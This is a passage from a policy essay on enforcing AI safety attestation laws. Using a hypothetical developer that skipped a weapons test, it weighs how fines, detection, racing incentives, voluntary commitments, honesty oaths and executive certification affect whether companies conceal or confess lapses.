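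The example also shows that Malik's objection to Becker depends on how concealment works. According to Sanchirico, Malik assumes that the state's efforts don't affect how much an extra dollar of hiding achieves. In the example they do, because concealment removes a share of the risk, and there is less risk to remove when the state searches less. If the state raised the penalty tenfold and cut the initial detection probability to a tenth, as Becker might recommend, violators would spend the same amount on hiding as before. Raising the penalty alone increases hiding under either assumption.

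### How much to violate, and who confesses

Developers also choose how large a violation to commit. A company that has already arranged its records to hide one missing test may need little extra effort to hide a second. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that when offenders can hide, harsher punishment or more enforcement doesn't necessarily reduce crime and may even increase it.

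*What You Don't See Can't Hurt You* (Curry and Mongrain, 2004), a paper about laws on drugs, gambling and prostitution, models an offender who chooses both how much illegal activity to engage in and how much to hide it. The penalty grows in proportion to the activity. Among those who still offend, a higher penalty reduces illegal activity only if each extra dollar spent on hiding removes a smaller share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. If every dollar removes the same share, as in the exponential example, a higher penalty leaves the activity unchanged. If each dollar removes a growing share, a higher penalty increases it.

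This is consistent with the table, where the size of the violation is fixed and a higher penalty always makes lying less attractive. A tougher law could lead some developers to run all their tests and others to skip more than before.

Developers also differ in how well they can hide. Suppose the penalty is $100 million and there are two violators, a good hider with *k* = 1 and a poor one with *k* = 0.1. If admission costs $4 million, both will confess, but this reduces the poor hider's cost of a violation from $20.99 million to $4 million. If admission costs $20 million, the poor hider still confesses and the good one lies. *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) proves a related result, that when violators differ in their risk of getting caught, the best scheme induces only those at high risk to report. Confessions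 would therefore give regulators a poor sample of what goes wrong, because the developers best at hiding would be missing from it.

### What a duty to attest adds

Without a duty to attest, Northmere could have kept quiet about the test. The duty makes silence an offence and a false statement a further offence, so *S* now includes penalties for both the missed test and the lie.

Whether that is enough to make Northmere confess depends on the sizes of the two fines. This example assumes that courts impose the maximum fine for each violation and that Northmere faces no other losses. In California, where the cap is $1 million per violation, admitting the missed test costs $1 million for certain. Lying about it risks $2 million, but with a 30% chance of detection the expected cost is $0.6 million, so Northmere would do better to lie. In New York, if a court counted the lie as a later violation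 with a $3 million cap, the total at risk would be $4 million. With *k* = 1, Northmere would spend about $180,000 on concealment, and its expected cost including that spending would be $1.18 million, slightly more than the $1 million cost of admitting.

If violators can't hide and the chance of detection is 30%, confessing is the better choice only when the fine for lying is more than 2.3 times the fine for the violation. Sanchirico argues that the penalty for any cover-up has to exceed the penalty it helps to avoid. But he thinks this approach runs into trouble, because punishing a cover-up gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up. For example, the bank Morgan Stanley stonewalled when a court ordered it to hand over emails in a fraud case, and did so again when the court ordered it to produce documents about the stonewalling.

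Fines are only part of *S*. A developer that a regulator exposes as a liar might also lose customers, government contracts or lawsuits. If those losses are small, the American caps give developers little reason to hide. When *k* is 1, spending even a dollar on concealment isn't worthwhile until the total at risk passes $3.3 million. Northmere's $2 million in California is below that threshold, and its $4 million in New York is only slightly above it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that rich technology companies often treat fines as an item in the annual budget, and a company that does so may break the rule without concealing much. The worry that fines encourage hiding is more plausible in Europe, where fines are much higher. If a developer faces a €300 million fine, the same formula in euros gives €4.5 million of spending on concealment and a detection probability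 of one in 300.

A named signer has different incentives from the company. Suppose the release earns Northmere $2.5 million and earns its chief executive a $50,000 bonus. If exposure would cost her $2 million in future earnings, a 10% chance of detection would be enough to make signing a false attestation against her financial interest, even if it would still be profitable for the company. The company could get around this by paying her more or by having someone sign who doesn't know about the missed test. California and New York require no signature, so their laws don't create this personal deterrent.

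The written statement may also change *k*. Sanchirico argues that lying without getting caught may take as much work as catching the liar, because the liar has to foresee every check and prepare for it. A developer that falsely states "We ran the weapons test on the final version" needs a log with a plausible date, records of computer use that match it and an engineer who will say he was there, while one that states "We take testing seriously" needs none of this. A narrow claim therefore makes concealment less effective, which is another reason for lawmakers to prefer one.

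Companies can respond by creating fewer records. Lawyers routinely advise, "Don't put it in writing," but Sanchirico notes that people who take no notes forget what they agreed and have to redo work. An AI developer could also avoid bad results by choosing not to test. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* assumes that the state can't punish some forms of hiding, such as failing to create incriminating evidence. The paper finds that deterring the forms the state can punish doesn't necessarily reduce hiding.

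A law could instead require developers to keep specified test logs, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. A missing log would then be a violation in itself, and an inspector could establish it without proving that anyone lied. Tabbach and Nussim's *Controlling Avoidance* distinguishes regulating concealment in advance from punishing it afterwards, and finds that advance regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to hide.

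A duty to attest sometimes changes nothing. If nobody can discover the missed test, the expected penalty for lying is zero, however large the fine. The same is true if no fine applies to the developer, as with companies below New York's revenue threshold, unless exposure would hurt it in some other way. An officer who honestly and reasonably believes that the test took place will sign without weighing the penalty. And a developer may write a framework so vague that its attestation can't be false.

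A duty can also be too weak to prevent a lapse. If skipping the test is worth $30 million to Northmere, none of the penalties in the table will deter Northmere from skipping it, and the duty can only affect whether Northmere admits the lapse afterwards.

### More than one mind

The model treats a developer as one person with one budget. At Northmere, six people know about the test, and none of them bears the company's costs. If each has a 5% chance of telling someone outside, independently of the others, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of them will. If only two people knew, the chance would be just under 10%. The company can reduce its risk by telling fewer people, but then safety staff may not learn about problems they could have fixed.

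The people who know may also fall out with each other. Sanchirico suggests that prosecutors exploit this by offering deals to individuals, which gives an employee a reason to keep a private copy of an incriminating document and reduces what the company gains by shredding its own. At Northmere, the head of safety might order his engineers to delete the test schedule and still not know whether any copies remained. Such deals would lower *k* without raising the company's fine.

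It may also be unclear whether there was a violation. Northmere's lawyers might argue that two weeks of extra training didn't make a new "final version", or that the lapse wasn't material. If they have an even chance of winning, then with a $10 million penalty and *k* = 1, the expected cost of lying falls from $2.10 million to $1.41 million. Northmere would give up that argument by admitting a violation, so it would need a bigger discount to do so. The model therefore predicts fewer confessions where the framework is ambiguous, though in those cases the company may be able to defend its statement as sincere.

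Mistaken accusations weaken the incentive to comply. If a regulator wrongly penalises 10% of developers that comply and rightly penalises 30% of those that don't, complying reduces a developer's risk of a penalty by only 20 percentage points. Sanchirico adds that innocent people spend effort protecting themselves from wrongful liability. So a developer that has followed every rule may still have its lawyers remove anything quotable from its reports, and an outsider might mistake that caution for guilt.

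### Developers that need approval again next year

A developer that needs the state's permission for each new model has more at stake than one fine. *Certified Safe (2024)* proposes such a system for the most advanced AI, based mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, and argues that only "extraordinary circumstances" are likely to make a developer attempt evasion. The argument comes from Carpenter and Ezell, who observed in *An FDA for AI?* that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones. Even a profitable company therefore wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next drug. AI models become outdated faster than drugs because better ones overtake them every year. A developer that lost the regulator's trust might face slower, stricter or more expensive approvals and soon fall far behind.

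In the model, the value of future approvals is a large addition to *S*. Suppose it raises the total penalty to $1 billion. If *k* is 1, the developer spends $5.70 million on hiding, its chance of detection drops to one in a thousand, and lying costs $6.70 million. That is only $2.3 million more than at a penalty of $100 million, so the threat of losing future approvals adds little deterrence if concealment is easy. *Certified Safe* accepts that developers are more likely to evade when detection is unlikely. Under its proposal, officials would watch some experiments, repeat a sample of them and inspect the sites. Much of the deterrence would probably come from these checks.

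*Certified Safe* describes how Boeing covered up what it knew about unsafe systems while the 737 MAX was being certified, and suggests that aircraft makers may be less afraid of regulators because they don't constantly need approval for new designs. That explanation works less well for Volkswagen. Carmakers need American emissions certificates for every model year, so Volkswagen had many future approvals to lose, yet it put devices that cheated on emissions tests in 11 million vehicles. The cheating was hard to see from outside, and Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations until an employee defied his supervisors and told them the truth.

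The argument also assumes that future approvals will still matter. *Certified Safe* lists secret use of an unapproved model inside the company among the hardest enforcement problems, and says the temptation may be greatest when immensely valuable AI seems close. A developer that expected its current model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals would have little reason to care about next year's approval. These may be the extraordinary circumstances that *Certified Safe* refers to, and evasion would be most dangerous in them.

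A developer must also be able to predict what will please the regulator. Carpenter (2024), summarising his paper with Ezell, says approval regulation may fit AI badly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in 2026 that the federal government had held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI without anyone knowing what had made them too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. It thought the United States might have approval regulation in practice without having formally adopted it. If so, developers do have future approvals to lose, but they have less reason to behave well when they can't tell whether it will help them win approval.

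Repeated approvals could also discourage confession. Suppose a delay to its next model would cost Northmere $50 million, and the regulator imposes the delay whether a developer admits a lapse or is caught. With a $1 million fine for the missed test, admitting costs $51 million for certain. If lying adds another $1 million fine and *k* is 1, the expected cost of lying is about $3.7 million. The threat of a delay would give Northmere more reason to run the test in the spring, but much more reason to lie once it had missed the test. The regulator could promise not to delay developers that come forward, but it would then have to fine them enough that skipping the test and confessing afterwards doesn't become the cheapest plan.

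## Compulsory and voluntary commitments among competing developers

Northmere's gain from skipping the weapons test depends partly on its rivals. The two-week delay costs it a little revenue if no other developer is close to a release, but it might lose the market if a rival is about to launch a similar model. In that case, a fine that would deter a lone developer may be too small to deter Northmere.

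Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Decisions in a game may differ from those in a company, but most of the theory assumes that companies behave similarly.

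### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that several later papers extend. Two developers race to build a powerful AI system, which takes *W* rounds at normal speed. Each round, a safe developer pays a cost *c* and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* > 1. They also share a small market benefit *b* each round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize *B*, which they split if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p*ᵣ of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned.

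The table gives Northmere's average pay-off per round when *W* is 100, *B* is 10,000, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 60%. It leaves out any chance of getting caught.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Northmere is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Northmere is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Northmere does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were safe.

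The model is evolutionary: developers copy whoever is doing well rather than calculating their best move. Each of the 100 developers follows a strategy and races against the others in pairs. From time to time, a developer compares its pay-off with another's, and the larger the other's advantage, the more likely it is to switch to the other's strategy. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails.

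When the prize is much larger than the other pay-offs, the results depend only on *s* and *p*ᵣ. Two safe developers earn *B*/2*W* each per round, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − *p*ᵣ)*sB*/2*W*. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/*s*. But copying favours safety only when *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of disaster keeps developers safe without any rule. Below 33%, they are better off taking the risk. The range between the thresholds is a "dilemma zone", where everyone would gain from safety but unsafe conduct spreads. Adding developers widens this zone, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

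The same pay-offs suggest that honest attestations could help by themselves if the chance of disaster is between about 67% and 78%. In that range, a developer would rather be safe as long as its rival is too, so credible news that the rival is safe could persuade it to take precautions. Between 33% and 67%, a developer does better by skipping precautions even if it knows its rival is safe, and only a penalty or reward would change that.

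### Punishing every unsafe developer

The 2019 model also includes a simple form of enforcement, in which an unsafe developer may be exposed in any round and lose that round's benefit. In a short race this hardly matters, because the developer can still win the prize. In a very long race, where the yearly market matters more than the prize, the chance of exposure largely determines who behaves safely. A fine that is large relative to a year's revenue may therefore do little to deter developers who think the decisive breakthrough is close.

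Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, tried punishments that slow the violator down. Some safe developers punish unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them, which also slows the punishers down. This reduces unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, especially when it slows the punisher only a little and the violator a lot. But such punishment also spreads where the chance of disaster is low, and there it stops developers from taking risks that would have left them better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

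Rewards avoid the problem because risk-taking still prevails where the chance of disaster is low, even if safe developers help each other to go faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. In the dilemma zone, however, rewards are usually less effective than punishment, unless they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment may work better when the danger is clearly high.

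The worry about over-regulation depends on how these models define welfare. They count only the developers' average pay-off, and in the basic version a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. By that measure, working 50% faster is worth up to a one-in-three chance of disaster. The 2019 paper also considers damage shared among the developers, which doesn't change its short-race results, but it still leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each disaster also costs outsiders nine times the prize. The disaster risk above which society prefers safety then falls from 33% to about 3%. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, nine times may well be too low. Over-regulation is therefore a much better argument against strict rules for ordinary software than against strict rules for catastrophic risks.

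### Letting developers stay out

To avoid over-regulation, a regulator would have to know the chance of disaster in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way around this problem. Before a race between two developers, each can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. Developers that stay out can act unsafely without penalty, while those that join and then break the commitment face a sanction. Developers in the model follow one of five strategies.

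| Strategy | Joins? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the rival joins, otherwise unsafe; punishes a partner that cheats |
| Passive member | Yes | Same as the enforcer, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent | No | Always safe |

With the same values of *W*, *B*, *b*, *c* and *s* as before, open risk-takers prevail when the chance of disaster is low, enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independents when the chance is high. Each outcome is the one developers would prefer as a group. Punishing all unsafe conduct does worse, because it suppresses useful risk-taking if it burdens the punisher little and the punished heavily, and if it is inefficient, developers still act unsafely in much of the dilemma zone.

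Voluntary commitment works because an enforcer doesn't stay safe when its rival refuses to commit. The two then race on equal terms, so refusing brings no advantage over an enforcer. Which strategy spreads therefore depends on what two developers earn when both use it. Two enforcers earn the safe pay-off, and two open risk-takers earn the unsafe one. Comparing these pay-offs also determines which behaviour the group prefers, so developers adopt that behaviour without anyone having to know where the 33% threshold is.

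Punishing a cheat fails when it slows the enforcer too much. Suppose punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If it also cuts the enforcer's speed from 1 to 0.7, the enforcer finishes in about 142 rounds, well before the cheat, which would need 198. If it cuts the enforcer's speed to 0, the cheat eventually wins. Han and colleagues find that cheats can survive under this less efficient punishment. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead, with similar results, but a weak sanction produces less safety in the dilemma zone. A pledge without a penalty, such as the White House accord, does not slow a cheat.

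Voluntary joining also fails when outsiders bear the damage. In the example where a disaster does outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, developers would openly race at any chance of disaster below 33%, while society would want them to stop at 3%. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue more generally in *Both Eyes Open* that voluntary agreements don't account for harm to outsiders, so they can't replace government targets that apply to everyone.

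The laws in California and New York fall somewhere between compulsory and voluntary commitments. A large developer can't opt out, but it can write a weak framework, which is a little like opting out. Rivals in the model can see at once who has refused to commit, but a weak framework is harder to spot because someone has to read it closely to notice that it promises very little.

### Paying regulators to catch violators or to deter them

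Bova and colleagues also study a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them. A regulator can invest in good tools, which cost 1 unit and give it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. Without that investment, it catches none. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see how much effort their regulator makes before they decide how to behave.

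The government could pay regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. Or it could pay every regulator 1.2 and take the money back from any that lets an unsafe company through. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme a vigilant incentive. The table shows what a regulator earns after costs.

| How companies behave | Bounty, invests | Bounty, doesn't invest | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, doesn't invest |
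|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The bounty fails because good regulators deter violations. Once companies learn to behave safely under a good regulator, the regulator has no violations to catch and loses what it invested. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty wouldn't help, since the regulator would still never collect it. The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence itself, so a good regulator keeps its money when there are no violations.

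Private regulation can still fail. If companies become safe out of habit, a lazy regulator earns more than a diligent one, so standards slip and unsafe conduct returns. If even good regulators can't deter companies, regulators give up. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in these failures because, in their model, they happen mostly where society would prefer companies to take risks. A government regulator with the same 60% detection rate would deter all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, but it would also slow companies down where the risk is low. They find that over-regulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough, for example 20% of the benefit of getting the technology early. This weakens their case for preferring private regulators when the risks are catastrophic.

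The vigilant incentive also requires the government to discover what a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. If it discovers only some of the misses, then at a payment of 1.2, investing is worthwhile only if that share exceeds 83%. Doubling the payment lowers this threshold to about 42%. A government that could find that many violations by itself might not need private regulators.

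### Cheating that stays hidden

In the model of voluntary commitments, an enforcer always notices a broken promise after one round, but Northmere's rivals can't see the missing test. Suppose an enforcer discovers cheating in only some races and never learns of it in the rest. With a 60% chance of disaster and punishment that burdens the enforcer little, a developer gains by cheating an enforcer if the chance of discovery is below about 17%. For honest commitment to spread by copying, the chance of discovery has to be above about 31%. If the chance of disaster is only 40%, this second threshold rises to about 54%, because cheats have less to fear from disaster itself. Voluntary commitments therefore seem to need a good deal of checking, though these numbers are only illustrative.

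Hidden cheating also makes copying less plausible. A rival can see that Northmere released its model first but not that it skipped a test, so the rival may copy Northmere's published framework and remain slower without knowing why. Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may look ahead more and imitate less than their model assumes. These simulations also include 50 or 100 developers, whereas only a handful lead the field.

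Some newer models leave out the copying and assume that rivals learn of each other's actions late. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did, but each learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delays are long enough on average, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when the firms have moderate trust in each other, shorter delays can tempt each to wait until the other has stopped, and only still shorter delays make immediate stopping stable again.

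Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) deals with secret progress more directly. Two firms agree to advance no faster than safety research, but each can see the other's models only after they are deployed. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and deployment takes six months, a firm that secretly races can build up a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The agreement fails however short the delay in detection if the risk of disaster is low, and can hold despite any delay if the risk is high. At intermediate risk, it holds only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay. Reports published on release day, like those that California and New York require, can't shorten it, because rivals can already see the model by then.

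Checks on compliance may also have to improve over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused AI development and pay to monitor each other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can get ahead faster, and the other needs more monitoring to deter it. In the paper's illustrative example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and if the cost doubles, the agreement is never worthwhile. The model is about governments, but a regulator that checks companies' attestations could face the same problem.

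In these models, the main deterrent to a violation is that rivals will respond once they find out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for instance, assumes that when one country detects another's secret violation, it abandons the agreement and races. That threat can deter a firm from secretly building a stronger model, since rivals will see the model when it is deployed. It does much less to deter Northmere, because rivals can see what a released model can do but not whether anyone tested it.

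## Whether signing makes people more honest

Northmere's chief executive can find out whether the company ran its weapons test, but its rivals cannot see whether it did. If the law made her sign the declaration herself, signing could change her behaviour in two ways. It might remind her, just before she commits herself, that she wants to be honest. It might also expose her to personal legal risk if the declaration were false. Psychologists have tested the effect of such reminders, mostly in games played for a few dollars. The evidence on legal risk comes mainly from American executives, who have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002.

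### The signature at the top of the form

In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman published a paper claiming that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Signing first supposedly reminded people of ethics before they had a chance to cheat. In one laboratory study, 101 participants solved maths puzzles for a dollar per puzzle, then reported their own scores and travel costs on a mock tax form. The experimenters could secretly check the scores. They found that 79% of those who signed at the bottom exaggerated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In a field study of 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more. Insurers often charge more for heavier use, so the higher figures looked like greater honesty.

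Moving a signature box seems cheap, and governments around the world tried to apply the finding. One local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time on it. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 participants, including a close repeat of the puzzle experiment with twelve times as many people. Signing first made no significant difference in any of them. The five original authors joined this paper, which also reported that the two groups of customers in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, far more than the 2,400-mile effect.

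In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates published research, and a group of anonymous researchers showed that the insurance data were fabricated. Between the two odometer readings, about as many cars had gone 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and none had gone more than 50,000. Thousands of customers had apparently written down their mileage without rounding it. Half the rows looked like copies of the other half with a small random number added, and the copies were in a different font. Data Colada could not tell from the file who had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper that year.

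Two years later, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, reported tampering in the puzzle study too. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas, which suggested that someone had moved rows by hand from one group to another. The eight suspicious rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction. Simonsohn and his colleagues identify Francesca Gino as the only author who handled that study's data. She denies the allegations of fabrication. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that a federal judge ruled for the university in November 2026 on all eight claims in her lawsuit. She has asked the judge to reconsider one of them, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court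 to Reconsider Ruling*.

There is therefore no good evidence that the position of a signature matters. Kristal and colleagues explicitly leave open whether people are more honest when they sign than when they don't sign at all.

### Oaths compared with no oath

Nina Mazar, an author of both papers, discusses that question on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for the data behind their joint work. She lists several studies in which people who signed a pledge beforehand reported more honestly than people who signed nothing, and one study of exams in which a pledge increased cheating.

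Adding a second signature to a form seems to achieve little. Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, studied 627,242 taxpayers in Guatemala. Before reaching the online tax form, which already ended with a signature box, some had to type their names under a promise to fill it out honestly. They declared no more tax than anyone else. Five other messages in the same pop-up window also failed, including one about legal proceedings against taxpayers, so the window may have been a bad place to get people's attention.

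The largest experiment on honesty oaths appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. Janis Zickfeld and 41 other researchers recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, according to the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, on which they paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They faced no penalty for underreporting. Some participants took one of 21 oaths, and a control group took none.

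Ten of the oaths made people more honest and eleven had no effect, according to Young's *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (2025). On average, an oath raised the share of income that participants reported by 3.9 percentage points, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). Young reports that the best oath cut lost tax from 21% to 11.6%, while IESE gives a slightly smaller effect of 8.5 percentage points. The table shows how much an oath's effect depended on its content.

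| What the oath said or stressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Honesty when "reporting my final income from the sorting task" | Largest |
| Misreporting income is forbidden | Second largest |
| A report is either honest or it is not | Helped |
| Dishonesty leaves less money for the Red Cross | Helped |
| "I am an honest person" | None |
| "Honesty fosters trust in society" | None |
| The guilt that a dishonest person would feel | None |

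The researchers think specific wording makes it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves. Two of the oaths, including the most effective one, worked better when people retyped them instead of ticking a box. Taking the oath just before reporting, rather than before the sorting task, seemed to help a little, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Northmere's chief executive would have colleagues to protect, unlike the players in this game. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven studies of 7,566 people who could lie in private about a die roll or a guess. An oath by itself lowered the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. When participants were also committed to another person, such as a partner who would share the winnings, the odds fell by only about 5%, which could easily be chance. In *Can We Commit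 Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, a statistically weak result, and worked much better on lies that hurt the other player than on lies that benefited both.

At Northmere, a false declaration would protect the engineers and the head of safety as well as the signer, who might see it as loyalty. The reminder to be honest is likely to be weakest in this situation, so an attestation law probably has to rely more on the legal risk of signing falsely.

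### Executives who certify accounts

In June 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate or explain under oath why they couldn't. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) reports that more than 95% of the companies with an August deadline filed a certification in time. All those that failed to certify were bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems. CNN/Money's *SEC certification* (2002) names the energy company Dynegy and the cable company Adelphia among them.

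The Sarbanes-Oxley Act extended the duty to all listed companies that summer. Under section 302, both officers certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. An officer who had heard only that testing was "basically done" would find this harder to sign, because she would be vouching for the system that gave her that answer. Section 906 requires a further certificate, and an officer who wilfully certifies a false report under it can face a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison, as Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022) note in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*.

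If investors had doubted a company's accounts, its share price should have risen when the officers signed. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined the 688 companies with the August deadline and found no significant share-price reaction, either for those that signed or for those that didn't. Haslem's explanation, in a 2007 Florida State University news release, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

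Others disagree. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that the shares of certifying companies rose on average, and Bai and colleagues found gains for companies that signed in exactly the required form. Griffin and Lont (2003) found that share prices moved more than usual around the order and the signings, but did not examine whether they rose or fell. They argue that Bhattacharya and colleagues could have missed this because they compared price movements on those days with an average that included the same days. Griffin and Lont attribute the movements to uncertainty about what the new rules would cost, so they are not a sign that investors trusted the accounts more.

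Hirtle's own study of 40 bank holding companies is the most relevant to AI. She estimated that certification raised their share prices by 0.85% to 1%, with larger gains at banks whose assets were harder for outsiders to assess. AI developers are also hard for outsiders to assess, so their signatures might be more informative than a typical manufacturer's. But investors may have believed the bankers partly because the Federal Reserve already reviewed the banks' reports and spot-checked the figures behind them, and California has no such system for safety tests.

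Share prices show whether investors learned something, not whether executives became more honest. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) examined honesty more directly and found that companies whose officers had chosen to certify their accounts were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate earnings. But honest companies may simply have been more willing to sign. The effect of compulsory signatures is also difficult to isolate, because Sarbanes-Oxley introduced reports on internal controls and a new regulator for auditors at the same time.

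The legal risk may also be smaller than the maximum penalties suggest. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) reports that shareholders have tried and failed to use inaccurate section 302 certifications as evidence that executives meant to deceive them. A signature on a false report doesn't prove that the signer knew it was false. Personal risk therefore depends heavily on whether the statement says the signer checked.

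### The people who sign beneath the signer

No chief executive can personally check the accounts of a large company. Many companies therefore use chains of sub-certification, in which lower-level managers sign statements about their own areas and the top officers rely on these when they sign. The trade publication Compliance Week points out that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require these chains, but that they let executives "breathe a little easier". Carter Ledyard & Milburn describe the chains as a refuge for executives and say they have become more detailed and complex every year.

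A chain of signed statements can inform the person at the top. If Northmere's lead engineer had to sign a statement that he ran the weapons test on the released version, he would have to lie, refuse or tell someone that he hadn't. A refusal would be especially useful if it reached the chief executive and she waited for an explanation before signing her own statement.

If the engineer signed only that he was "not aware of any material non-compliance", the chain would mostly shield her. She would have a folder of reassuring statements and no test log. *Please Sign Here*, law firm guidance published by FindLaw, warns that although Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to hold the top officers responsible, sub-certification may shift responsibility to someone else or leave nobody sure who is responsible. The danger is greater under a law with a good-faith exception, like California's, because the folder would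 help Northmere argue that its false statement was reasonable.

Sub-certification may also discourage the people who know the truth from reporting it. In an experiment by Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, participants considered what an employee would do after learning that a superior had committed fraud. When the superior had signed a statement denying any fraud, participants felt less personal responsibility to report it and were less inclined to do so. The experiment measured intentions, not actual reports, but the result matters for AI laws that rely on whistleblowers. If Northmere's head of safety signed that all tests were complete, the engineers who knew otherwise might decide that the problem was now his responsibility.

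Companies could reduce both problems by having each person sign only for what they did or saw, and by attaching the evidence. The engineers could also send their statements to someone other than the head of safety, so that his signature doesn't replace theirs.

### Wording a safety attestation

The size of the effects in these games probably doesn't carry over to company officers. Players stood to gain a few dollars and knew exactly what they had earned. An officer may be protecting a release worth millions, lawyers may draft her statement, and she may not know what happened. An oath may also become routine if she signs it every year.

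The findings about wording are more likely to carry over. Specific oaths seem to work by removing excuses, and there are more excuses available about a developer's safety record than about a player's income. Northmere's chief executive could persuade herself with the same arguments about the "final version" and materiality that its lawyers might use. A sentence like "Northmere is committed to responsible AI and complies with its framework" allows those excuses. It also resembles the appeals to character and social responsibility that had no effect in the experiment.

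A better attestation might read: "Staff ran the biological-weapons test on the released version, after its last round of training. I have read the log. I list every exception below." The first sentence makes clear what "final version" means. The officer can't truthfully sign the second without having read the log, and if it is false, she can hardly blame a subordinate.

The list of exceptions is modeled on the SEC's order, which let executives explain why they could not certify. Without such a list, an officer who discovers one lapse must either lie or refuse to sign. Only five of the 833 companies that Bai and colleagues studied explained why they could not certify, but admitting one missed test is much less drastic than declining to certify a company's accounts.

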